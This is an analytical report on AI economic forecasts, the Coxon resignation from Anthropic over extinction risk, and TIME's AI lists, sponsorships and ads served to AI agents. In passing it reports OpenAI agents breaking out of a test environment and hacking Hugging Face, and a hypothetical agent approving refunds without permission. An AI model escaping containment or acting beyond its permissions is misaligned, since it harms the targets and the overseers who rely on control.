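In September 2026 Korinek, Jones, McCrory and two colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models the American economy up to 2030. The model divides workers into those in "cognitive" occupations, such as managers, professionals and office staff, who are exposed to AI, and everyone else, who isn't. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some of the exposed workers must look for jobs in the other group's occupations. Unemployment in the model depends on how many people have to move and how long the move takes.

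The researchers ran the model with three sets of assumptions:

| In 2030 (%) | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Change in cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Annual economic growth | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and it reaches only the lower end. In that scenario, AI affects about half of cognitive workers' tasks, automates 90 percent of that work, and creates no new tasks for them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this would probably require AI that improves itself, and reports that some outside economists thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

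Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also varied how quickly wages adjust. If wages hardly fall, extreme change raises overall unemployment to 15.2 percent. If wages fall freely, unemployment is only 3.1 percent, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. Amodei could therefore be wrong about unemployment but right that AI would badly hurt office workers.

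The model can't be used to test Amodei's figure for entry-level jobs because it doesn't distinguish entry-level workers from other cognitive workers. All of them earn the same wage and have the same chance of losing their jobs.

Reporters again focused on the extreme scenario. Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) put it in the headline and left the other two scenarios to the body of the article. The public seems to have been less alarmed. Anthropic's economists surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When the economists entered the answers into the model, the median result for unemployment in 2030 was 4.6 percent. The survey didn't ask people to predict unemployment, so this is only indirect evidence that they had not accepted Amodei's forecast.

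### What can be judged before May 2030

The forecast's shortest timeline was wrong, as unemployment was far below 10 percent one year after the interview. The claim that young people in jobs exposed to AI were the most vulnerable looks much more accurate, and McCrory agrees with it.

The five-year version of the forecast could still come true. Unemployment would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year from its November level to reach 10 percent by May 2030. Steady figures in 2026 don't rule that out, because the three scenarios, which range from modest to extreme, hardly differ before the end of 2027.

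Even in 2030, people may disagree about whether Amodei's forecast was right. A financial crisis could push unemployment above 10 percent even if AI had no effect. Nobody keeps an official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Amodei didn't say whether new jobs of other kinds would offset the losses. His "could", like Altman's "may", is consistent with either result. The forecast would have been much easier to check if he had given a probability and listed the occupations.

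Amodei has also changed his emphasis. In a January 2026 essay he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was saying that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he returned to the risk of lasting job losses. Articles that quote only the 2025 figures, or only the optimistic comments from May, leave out these changes.

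### A duty to warn, or an advertisement?

Amodei told Axios that the people who make AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He has backed policies that would cost his company money, including a "token tax" he suggested in the interview, which would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue each time someone paid to use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic published proposals for dealing with different levels of unemployment and pledged $350 million towards solutions, as Gizmodo reported. Anthropic also let its economists publish work that makes the forecast look extreme, which it would have little reason to do if the forecast were advertising.

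The forecast can also be read as marketing. Anthropic had released Claude 4 the week before, and Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting what his products could do. An employer who believes that AI can do half of all junior office work has a good reason to buy it. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Follows, the futurist whom Duffy quoted, saw the forecast as a mix of truth-telling, marketing and reputation management, and noted that Anthropic could later say it had warned everybody.

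Neither case is conclusive. Amodei risks little by endorsing a tax that no legislature is about to pass. But if he only wanted to sell Claude, he could have told employers that it would make their staff ten times as productive, a more pleasant message that doesn't invite regulation.

If Amodei was mainly warning people, Anthropic's internal forecasts should match his public ones, and its lobbyists should support a token tax when a bill has a real chance of passing. If he was mainly advertising, his warnings should cluster around product launches, and Anthropic's sales staff should be using the forecast to persuade employers to cut jobs. Anyone can check the launch dates, but the internal forecasts and sales presentations would have to come from Anthropic or someone who has worked there.

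## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026 and the dispute over warnings as promotion

Amodei's jobs forecast left people arguing over whether he was warning the public or advertising his products. In September 2026 the same argument broke out over the claim that AI might kill everyone. It started with Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old employee who resigned from Anthropic after four months. Within two days, his post on X had more than 150 million views.

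### From a newspaper exclusive to talk of a "psyop"

AI was already alarming people that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that month asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. On September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in a blog post.

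- September 8: Shortly before 8 p.m. in New York, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon, which the Greek outlet To Vima also carried. Within 20 minutes Coxon had posted a thread on X accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to the conservative outlet The Daily Wire.
- Overnight: Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon.
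- September 9: Fox Business and CBS News put Hubinger's estimate in their headlines, and the BBC reported it the same week. Coxon gave interviews to Fox News and CNN.
- September 11: *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four venture capitalists, released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" A psyop is a psychological operation, a campaign to manipulate opinion. One host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Coxon belonged to a broad effort to sink the AI industry, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents*.
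- September 13: Coxon's thread had reached 169 million views. By then Amodei had said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", a reply recorded by paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a technology blog.

Coxon's argument was more specific than the headlines. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, but he didn't call it fake. In his view, researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

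In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later. The headline called him a "whistleblower", although he wasn't exposing misconduct. Critics later used that word against him, asking what he had revealed.

### How an unknown employee reached an executive's audience

More senior people than Coxon had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about a million in 48 hours. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these cases and concludes that Coxon's argument was not obviously different from theirs.

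Coxon owed his standing to his employers, and a week earlier few reporters would have had reason to call him. But Anthropic was preparing to go public, which it did that November, and this made a resignation over safety a strong news story. Coxon also launched his warning much as a company launches a product, giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting on his own account.

Hubinger then gave editors a senior name to quote and a number. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. Without those replies, editors would have had only a recent recruit's word and could not have reported that the person responsible for the problem at Anthropic agreed.

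The timing probably helped too. In the commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Fortune AI reporter Forlini (2026) mentions the Hugging Face attack, which gave people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lichtenberg stresses anger about data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. Polls first showed majority opposition to them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Timing is a plausible explanation, but there have been too few resignations to establish it.

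Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can determine which of several similar warnings spreads widely. Cascades can spread true or false claims, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma.

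The audience was also smaller than some reports implied. The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person who sees a post several times can add several views.

### What criti-hype means

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. He was writing mainly about academics, journalists and other outside critics who accept promoters' claims of extraordinary change but present that change as a threat. For example, a critic might believe a social media company's boast that it can steer people's behaviour, and condemn the company for it without checking whether the boast is true. Vinsel thought criti-hype also drew attention away from duller problems that people actually had.

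Jones (2026) wrote *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* for a campaign against the harms of AI. The article applies the term "criti-hype" to Coxon and Hubinger but changes its meaning to exaggerated self-criticism that the industry uses to promote the power of its technology.

Jones's kind of criti-hype requires evidence of a promotional purpose, but a newspaper can commit Vinsel's kind without anyone intending it, by repeating an inflated account. Both kinds require the account to be inflated. The two sides dispute whether Coxon's warning was inflated, so calling it criti-hype assumes that one side is right.

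### Doom as advertising

Before Coxon resigned, The Independent had argued that when a company warns that its systems might kill everyone, it reminds people how powerful those systems might be, and can then ask for money to build safe ones.

Bode, who coined the phrase "CEO said a thing!" journalism, extended the argument to Coxon. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he argues that talk of doom helps technology companies by exaggerating what their software can do, preparing the way for laws that protect them from competition, distancing executives from their own bad decisions, and distracting the public from other harms. The harms he means include software that makes it harder for people to get health care, damage to workers and artists, and the weakening of American regulators. In an earlier post, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), he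 complains that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in the coverage.

In *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis accuses the press of treating self-serving company heads as experts and intellectuals. According to a commentary by Downes (2026), Jarvis thinks reporters should instead investigate the executives' philosophies, including longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Downes calls the essay overstated and crude but says "it's not wrong".

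Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept, that a choice between AI apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Ball describes extinction in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

These critics are right that the coverage gave a lot of space to industry insiders. But Bode weakens his case by attacking a claim that Coxon doesn't seem to have made. He says Coxon believes software will gain "full human-level awareness". In the posts quoted in news reports, Coxon says that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which wouldn't require awareness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage whether or not they had any experiences.

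In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make readers less concerned about immediate harms. Extinction warnings could still crowd those harms out of the news, because a reporter who spends a week on Coxon can't spend it on health insurers. Nobody has yet counted which stories newspapers dropped that September. The warnings could also have drawn attention to present harms. If Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres helped Coxon find his audience, interest in his warning may in turn have brought more attention to data centres.

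### Why the warnings may be sincere and worth reporting

Some of the best-known people who give these warnings have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, in line with Hubinger's figure, and Anthropic's marketing can't explain why he agrees.

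Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. Employees must stay six months to receive them, and he left two months early, when the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, as The Daily Wire stresses, so he could profit if fear made AI look more powerful. But in his thread he raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably hurt OpenAI's shares far more than his warning could help them.

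His accusation also undermined one of Anthropic's main selling points. The Journal noted that the company had emphasized responsible development when attracting investors, but Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan for the central safety problem. An advertising department would be unlikely to choose either message weeks before a share sale. Even The Daily Wire, which thinks the episode was a deliberate operation, compares it to Taco Bell launching a burrito by describing its effect on customers' intestines.

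People who doubt the danger can still believe the warnings are sincere. Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, but has become increasingly convinced by conversations with sources connected to the AI companies that commitment to futurist ideas, more than the need to impress investors, explains much of what the companies do.

Warnings can also lead to laws that cost companies money. The Daily Wire cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress, only three of them Republicans, who responded to Coxon by calling for AI regulation. The risk of regulation is a strong argument against the theory that warnings are advertising when the proposed law is a ban, because a company can't sell a model it isn't allowed to build. The argument is weaker when the proposal is expensive safety tests that large companies can afford and small rivals can't.

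Companies may want one law and resist another. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked that autumn, was tougher in some ways than the Frontier Act, a proposal already under discussion, and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The statement that Anthropic supports regulation can therefore be true without showing whether the company wants stricter rules.

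A claim can help a company and still be true. Suppose an engineer leaves Tellmere and says that its call-centre agent has learned to approve refunds without permission and could empty clients' accounts. Buyers might conclude that the agent is remarkably clever, and Tellmere's sales might rise. That possible benefit is a good reason to check the refund records, but it doesn't show whether the agent approved refunds without permission. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the executives' reasons for warning may be self-serving, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

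The confirmation from Coxon's colleagues is good evidence for the claim in his thread that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Hubinger and Marks may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also work among people who share their assumptions.

### The complaint that the press spreads panic

Some people in the industry think the press was too kind to Coxon for the opposite reason. They want AI developed quickly and think the coverage frightened the public. On the podcast *All-In*, David Sacks, an investor and ally of Donald Trump, asked what new evidence Coxon had brought and answered that "this is all just vibes". Sacks thought the groups behind such warnings wanted a federal department of AI. Columbia Journalism Review says the show has long supported rapid, unregulated growth, and groups it with TBPN,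 which OpenAI bought in the spring, and other podcasts that technology insiders make for each other.

The Daily Wire set out a fuller version of the theory in an opinion article, relying partly on timing. Officers of three AI policy organizations shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. All three organizations, or their affiliates, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, on the advice of the same fund. Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with any third party.

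The 20 minutes between the newspaper's exclusive and the thread show that Coxon planned his announcement, as people who give exclusives usually do, but not that Anthropic planned it. A donor worried about AI would naturally fund groups with the same worry, and those groups would share a post they agreed with. The Daily Wire did not produce any messages arranging the posts in advance, which would have been real evidence of a campaign.

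The theorists also disagree about who was supposed to benefit. Palihapitiya suspected an attempt to sink the industry, while The Daily Wire thought Anthropic wanted regulations that would eliminate its competitors. The Daily Wire still concluded the concerns deserved serious attention.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, had been making a more developed criticism for years. Weiss-Blatt argues that journalists give too much prominence to people who predict doom and tell readers too little about the network of donors and organizations that promotes those predictions. This criticism bears on the reply that many who warn have nothing to sell, because a charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe needs donations even if it sells no AI product, and alarm may help it raise them.

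Reporters should therefore disclose who funds the campaigners as well as who employs the executives, though neither a grant nor a salary proves that a warning is false. The same standard applies to *All-In*'s hosts, who invest in technology and could lose money if Congress restricts AI.

Bode, Sacks and Jones all accuse the press of repeating Coxon's claims without asking for evidence, though Bode and Sacks would agree on little else. Forlini wanted documents or specific examples from Coxon, and quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who thought such vague warnings would produce fear and "terrible policy".

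### Three news reports

The complaint is easy to test on a small scale. The three reports below are the Journal's exclusive, the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Report | Evidence offered | Independent researchers | Meaning of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, September 8 | Recent hacks by AI models | None quoted | No probability given |
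| Axios, September 9 | A list of possible routes to catastrophe | Hinton's estimate, but no new interview | Explained briefly |
| Associated Press, September 10 | Models breaking out of test environments | None quoted | No probability given |

The Journal used the hacks to illustrate how AI systems can adopt harmful goals and hide them. The hacks do show that agents can break rules and cause harm, but the report didn't explain how AI could go from hacking a website to killing everyone. Besides Coxon, it quoted Altman and Pachocki of OpenAI and a line from a safety researcher who had left Anthropic earlier in the year, so every researcher it quoted worked or had worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. The report couldn't have included Hubinger's estimate because he had not yet published it.

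Hubinger's figure had been in headlines for a day when the Associated Press story appeared in Fortune, but the story mentioned only that two current employees agreed with Coxon. It raised the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, but attributed it to unnamed "skeptics". The story named no independent researchers, though they could have helped. Coxon, Anthropic and OpenAI had not answered the agency's requests for comment.

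Axios explained the claim most fully. It said that inside an AI company "10 percent" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, and that nobody would accept such a risk from an aeroplane. But it listed Amodei's 25 percent beside Hinton's estimate, although Amodei meant the chance of things going "really, really badly" and Hinton meant the chance of extinction. It quoted no researcher who thought the risk was tiny.

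A separate Axios newsletter, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), acknowledged that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" but argued that it would be reckless not to take them seriously. Axios reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. This is useful evidence of sincerity, but it comes from industry sources talking to reporters who depend on access to them.

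### What "more than 10 percent" means

Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and, in the next sentence, personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. McGreevy's (2026) Fox Business headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both the "over" and the decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* dropped the decade and attached the figure to "could", which might mean only that AI would be capable of killing everyone. The San Francisco site SFist reduced "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent in its headline.

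*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), the SFist story, did include an important qualification. Hubinger had said he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence that might arise if AI systems began to improve themselves.

His figure measures how strongly he believes something. An airline can calculate an accident rate from millions of past flights, but there is no similar record for extinction caused by AI. A reporter could still have asked him how he reached his figure. Suppose one researcher sees a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40 percent chance of losing control of it if it arrives, and a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if that happens. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Another researcher might choose 80, 25 and 50 percent and get the same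 result. They would disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how hard it will be to control, and other experts could question each estimate separately.

Waiting ten years won't settle much either. A reader might think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who sees a 10 percent chance that humanity won't survive the decade and one who sees a 1 percent chance. Those forecasts imply survival chances of 90 and 99 percent. If humanity has survived in 2036, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 percent.

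Earlier signs would be more useful. Coxon told the Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. The newspaper did not explain what "out of control" would look like.

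## Magazine covers, ranked lists and sponsored articles

Coxon's warning became news because he had just resigned. Magazine covers and annual lists run on a schedule, so an outlet can plan them months ahead and sell sponsorship around them. The American news magazine TIME publishes several annual lists, and its owner runs a company that sells AI.

### The architects of AI

On December 11, 2025, TIME named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year. The cover story, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (Campbell, 2025), begins with Nvidia's Jensen Huang looking exhausted until somebody plays an Aerosmith song and he puts on his black leather jacket. TIME interviewed Huang for 75 minutes and spoke to the heads of AMD, Baidu and SoftBank. The story describes such "tech titans" as having "grabbed the wheel of history".

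The story also includes a good deal of reporting that is unfavourable to those executives. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, explain why they are suing OpenAI. An investor, Paul Kedrosky, sees all the signs of a financial bubble. Explaining its choice, TIME warned that a handful of business leaders held more power than anyone had since the Gilded Age, the era of great American fortunes in the late 19th century. The German broadcaster DW noted that Hitler and Stalin had both received the title, which isn't a prize for good behaviour.

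Even so, the cover gave other outlets a reason to run a story. The Associated Press report that Fortune carried, *Time names 'Architects of AI' as its 2025 Person of the Year* (Catalini, 2025), repeated in its headline TIME's phrase about a year when the technology's "full potential roared into view". Someone who saw only that headline would have seen the enthusiasm but no mention of the lawsuits.

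Forecasts are the weakest part of TIME's cover story. It gives Huang's prediction that AI will multiply the world's annual output by five, without a date or a second opinion. It also repeats Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 20 percent "in the next one to five years", although he had given Axios that range seven months earlier. TIME did better with Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, who expects machines 10,000 times as smart as humans within a decade, by mentioning that he had lost more than $70 billion when the dot-com bubble burst.

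### What TIME says about its owner

TIME discloses its own interests in three bracketed sentences. Two are about its licensing deals with OpenAI and Amazon, and the third is about the investment in Anthropic by Salesforce, "where TIME owner Marc Benioff serves as CEO". Each disclosure appears next to the company it concerns.

Benioff's interest in AI goes beyond what that bracket mentions. Salesforce sells its own AI agents, and according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff*, he made a "hard pivot" to them and claimed that AI was doing up to half of the company's work. He also founded TIME Ventures, a firm with more than 200 investments, according to the World Economic Forum's *Marc Benioff*.

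TIME was less open in the press release for its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The release didn't mention that the same man owned TIME and ran Salesforce, although it named Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, among the people on the list. It also announced that TIME would run talks and hand out a special edition of the magazine at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference (TIME, 2024). One of the speakers was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

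The disclosures show that Benioff has interests in how TIME covers AI, but not that those interests shape what it prints. Savarese was one of 100 people on the list, and the chief scientist of a very large software company is a plausible choice whoever owns the magazine. The cover story's treatment of OpenAI, which has a contract with TIME, is also evidence against favorable coverage of business partners. Proving interference would take inside evidence, such as a message to an editor or an account from someone who worked on the list.

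### The list and its sponsors

TIME published its first AI list in 2023. Its editors and reporters choose the names after asking "industry leaders and dozens of expert sources" for recommendations, according to the press release for the 2025 list (TIME, 2025). The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, points out that a list based on suggestions from prominent people in a field partly measures whom the field would like to see recognised.

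The 2024 list included 40 chief executives, founders and co-founders. It also included critics of the industry, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, and a 15-year-old, Francesca Mani, who had campaigned against sexualised deepfakes after boys' use of AI images affected her and her friends. In TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), the "Leaders" category has 23 entries, and all but two are founders or executives of technology businesses. The exceptions are A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, and Arvind Raman, who was acting head of the US government's centre for testing AI. The list's other categories include Senator Bernie Sanders and Liz Shuler, president of America's largest union federation.

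Companies don't sponsor an entry on the list. They sponsor the list as a whole and the dinner that goes with it:

| Dinner | Sponsors | Sponsors' people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta | A Meta vice-president was among the guests |
| September 2024 | Cognizant, Northern Data Group | None among the speakers TIME named in advance |
| October 2025 | PepsiCo, Cognizant, General Catalyst, Qualcomm | Cognizant's chief executive was on that year's list |
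| September 2026 | Deloitte, Booking.com, Cognizant | The heads of Deloitte Consulting, Booking Holdings and Cognizant were among the announced speakers |

Cognizant, which sells computing services to businesses, sponsored the dinner in 2024, and its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, joined the list in 2025. One would expect that sequence if sponsors could buy a place, but also if they couldn't, because a big company that sells AI services has reason to sponsor AI events, and editors might well consider its chief executive influential. The State of AI found no sign that sponsors influenced who was named. A fair test would count how many of the sponsors' executives made the list and compare that with the number from similar companies that had never paid TIME.

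*Panelists Discuss AI's Potential Impacts, for Better or Worse, on the Economy* (Dodds, 2026) is TIME's report on a panel at the 2026 dinner with Kumar, Glenn Fogel of Booking Holdings, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Kumar and Fogel ran companies that had sponsored the event, and TIME's report then gave them credibility as commentators on the subject. The sponsorship contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they included a seat on the panel.

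TIME discloses sponsors in articles about its own events, but not always in the same place. Its report on the 2024 dinner named them in the last line. Schneid (2026), in *Women Business Leaders on How To Solve AI's Inclusivity Problem*, put "a sponsor of the Summit" in brackets directly after a PepsiCo executive's title. The second method is better because readers learn about the sponsorship as soon as the speaker is introduced. TIME also disclosed, in a footnote to the credits of one AI list, that two of its reporters had joined through a fellowship with outside funding.

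Editors take part in these events too. TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) mentions a breakfast about how marketing executives could use AI, which the magazine hosted with Meta during a week of advertising-industry events. TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, conducted an interview there.

The State of AI says the list has a "second job", which is to attract people to TIME's events. In 2026 TIME also held AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco, and it plans a forum in Washington. In September it added a list of technology and data executives. The page announcing that list also advertised the magazine's AI newsletter, whose readers it described as "concentrated in communications, reputation, corporate affairs, advisory and technology" (TIME, 2026), so many of them work on how companies appear in public.

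The same events business may pay for good reporting. The State of AI praises the 2026 list for its reporting, including an account of Mark Zuckerberg phoning the researcher Yann LeCun to try to talk him out of leaving Meta. TIME announced more AI reporters in three cities at the same time. Fortune also has an events business, which includes an AI conference called Brainstorm AI, with the consulting firm Accenture as its founding partner.

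### From the list to a press release

No one has shown that winners pay for a place on the list, but companies get a lot of publicity from it. TIME published the 2026 list on a Thursday morning in August. By lunchtime the robot maker AGIBOT and the picture agency Shutterstock had issued press releases about their own people, with quotations from executives. Reuters reported the list as news, and The Express Tribune ran that report the next day as *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026).

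Sometimes a newspaper publishes the company's version as news. *Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S named to 2025 TIME 100 AI List* (2025), in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, began with the company's announcement and said the recognition "highlights Kumar's visionary leadership", without attributing that opinion to Cognizant.

The consulting company Publicis Sapient (2026) put out a release that used its chief executive's place on the list to introduce claims about its products. It claimed that one unnamed client had fitted ten years of software modernisation into three, and that another had cut the cost of producing content by up to 45 percent. TIME had not endorsed either figure, but the release ended by sending readers to TIME's website. Google made similar use of a different list. Its *Alphabet is one of TIME's 100 most influential companies of 2026* (2026) quoted a TIME reporter's judgement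 that the company's bets on AI had "paid off, and then some".

In PR terms, the list is earned media that companies immediately turn into owned media. TIME's reporter wrote the sentence about Google independently, but Google chose it as the one to repeat.

### Articles written for advertisers

With a sponsored article, the company pays for the text itself. Large publishers have in-house studios for this work, staffed separately from the newsroom. The New York Times opened T Brand Studio in 2014, and TIME has Red Border Studios. TIME's studio shows potential clients its past work on a page called *Event Moments*, which includes two examples about AI. "Bringing AI Everywhere" has the line "Brought to you by Intel", and "Leaders Shaping the Future of AI" has the same line naming Northern Data Group, which co-sponsored the 2024 dinner.

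MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a custom content arm called Insights. In July 2023 Insights published *The great acceleration*, about how heads of information technology see generative AI, in partnership with Databricks, which sells software for storing data and building AI with it. The magazine accurately labels such work as sponsored and notes that its editorial staff did not write it. Still, Databricks is paying partly for the name of a magazine that readers associate with independent judgement.

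Paid membership is a cheaper way to get published. Forbes runs invitation-only councils, including one for technology executives, whose members pay a fee and can publish articles on the Forbes website. The articles are labeled "Council Post" and carry a note that membership is fee-based. Rolling Stone set up a similar council, and the Guardian reported in January 2021 that the magazine was asking "thought leaders" for a $1,500 annual fee and $500 up front. An editor may check a member's article, but the executive has to pay for membership to publish it. A reader who finds such an article about AI may assume that an editor invited the executive to write it.

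Some trade magazines sell the honour directly. A magazine that Tellmere's staff have never heard of might email to say it has picked the company as one of the "20 most promising AI companies". The magazine then sends an invoice for, say, $3,000, which covers a full-page profile, a logo for Tellmere's website and the right to reprint the article. If Tellmere refuses, the magazine gives the place to another company. The Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles consumer complaints, has warned small firms about such "vanity awards".

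These schemes are easy to confuse with awards that charge an entry fee, as many respectable ones do. Entrants pay that fee whether or not they win, so the judges have no direct financial reason to prefer one over another. In a vanity award only the winners pay, so the organiser loses money by choosing a company that won't.

### One advertisement taken apart

In the summer of 2026, TIME began selling sponsored text written mainly for machines. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that TIME makes a plain-text copy of each web page, which AI systems can read more easily than the designed version. Agents that request the page get this copy with one advertisement in it. The advertising company Mobian drafts the advertisement as questions and answers from the client's brief, and the client approves it. TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, called the product "an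 obvious extension of list sponsorship" because visits by bots jump whenever TIME publishes a new list.

One of the first buyers was the Project Management Institute (PMI), a non-profit that sells professional certificates. TIME placed PMI's advertisement between the headline of the Person of the Year story and the story itself. Both the advertisement and the story deal with whether companies get results from AI, though they don't cover the same product.

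| | PMI's advertisement | TIME's cover story |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Sponsored content", with PMI named as sponsor and source | None, but brackets disclose TIME's business ties |
| Byline | None | Three reporters |
| Sources | PMI's own surveys and reports | Executives, researchers, politicians, investors, users and a bereaved family |
| Results from AI | A "17-point increase in project success" for professionals who use AI tools | A "highly debated" study in which 95 percent of companies had no return |
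| Doubts | None | A possible bubble, job losses, deaths |

The advertisement is clearly labelled at the top, but below the label it looks much more like a reference work than a sales pitch, with a definition, tables of facts and a column headed "Source". Every figure in the tables comes from PMI, so the column makes the figures look independently checked when they were not.

The claim about AI is hard to assess because the advertisement doesn't give the number of people PMI asked, its definition of success, or the success rate to which the 17 points were added. Even if the figure is accurate, people who use AI tools may work for richer companies or on easier projects, and might have done better anyway. Another figure, that 82 percent of project management leaders expect AI to have "at least some impact" on their organisation, would include leaders who expect the impact to be harmful.

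The advertisement also gives two figures for how much more holders of PMI's main certificate earn. In a table, the median salary that holders report is 16 percent higher than other people's, and in a later answer it is 17 percent higher. The figures come from two editions of PMI's salary survey, so both may be right. PMI sells the certificate, and it doesn't mention that ambitious people are more likely both to take the exam and to earn more.

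TIME's reporters wrote that the study of returns was disputed, named the company behind each optimistic forecast and quoted people with opposing interests. The 95 percent and 17-point figures can both be true, since a project can finish on time and still earn the company nothing. A reader who saw only the advertisement would have no reason to consider that possibility.

TIME's event coverage falls somewhere between the two. *At TIME100 Impact Dinner, Leaders Discuss AI and the Future of Fashion* (Pillay, 2025) reported on a panel about a collaboration between Ralph Lauren and Microsoft. The article centred on Ask Ralph, the chatbot they had produced, which suggests outfits. A staff reporter wrote the piece, but TIME had also put on the event.

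### How many readers notice

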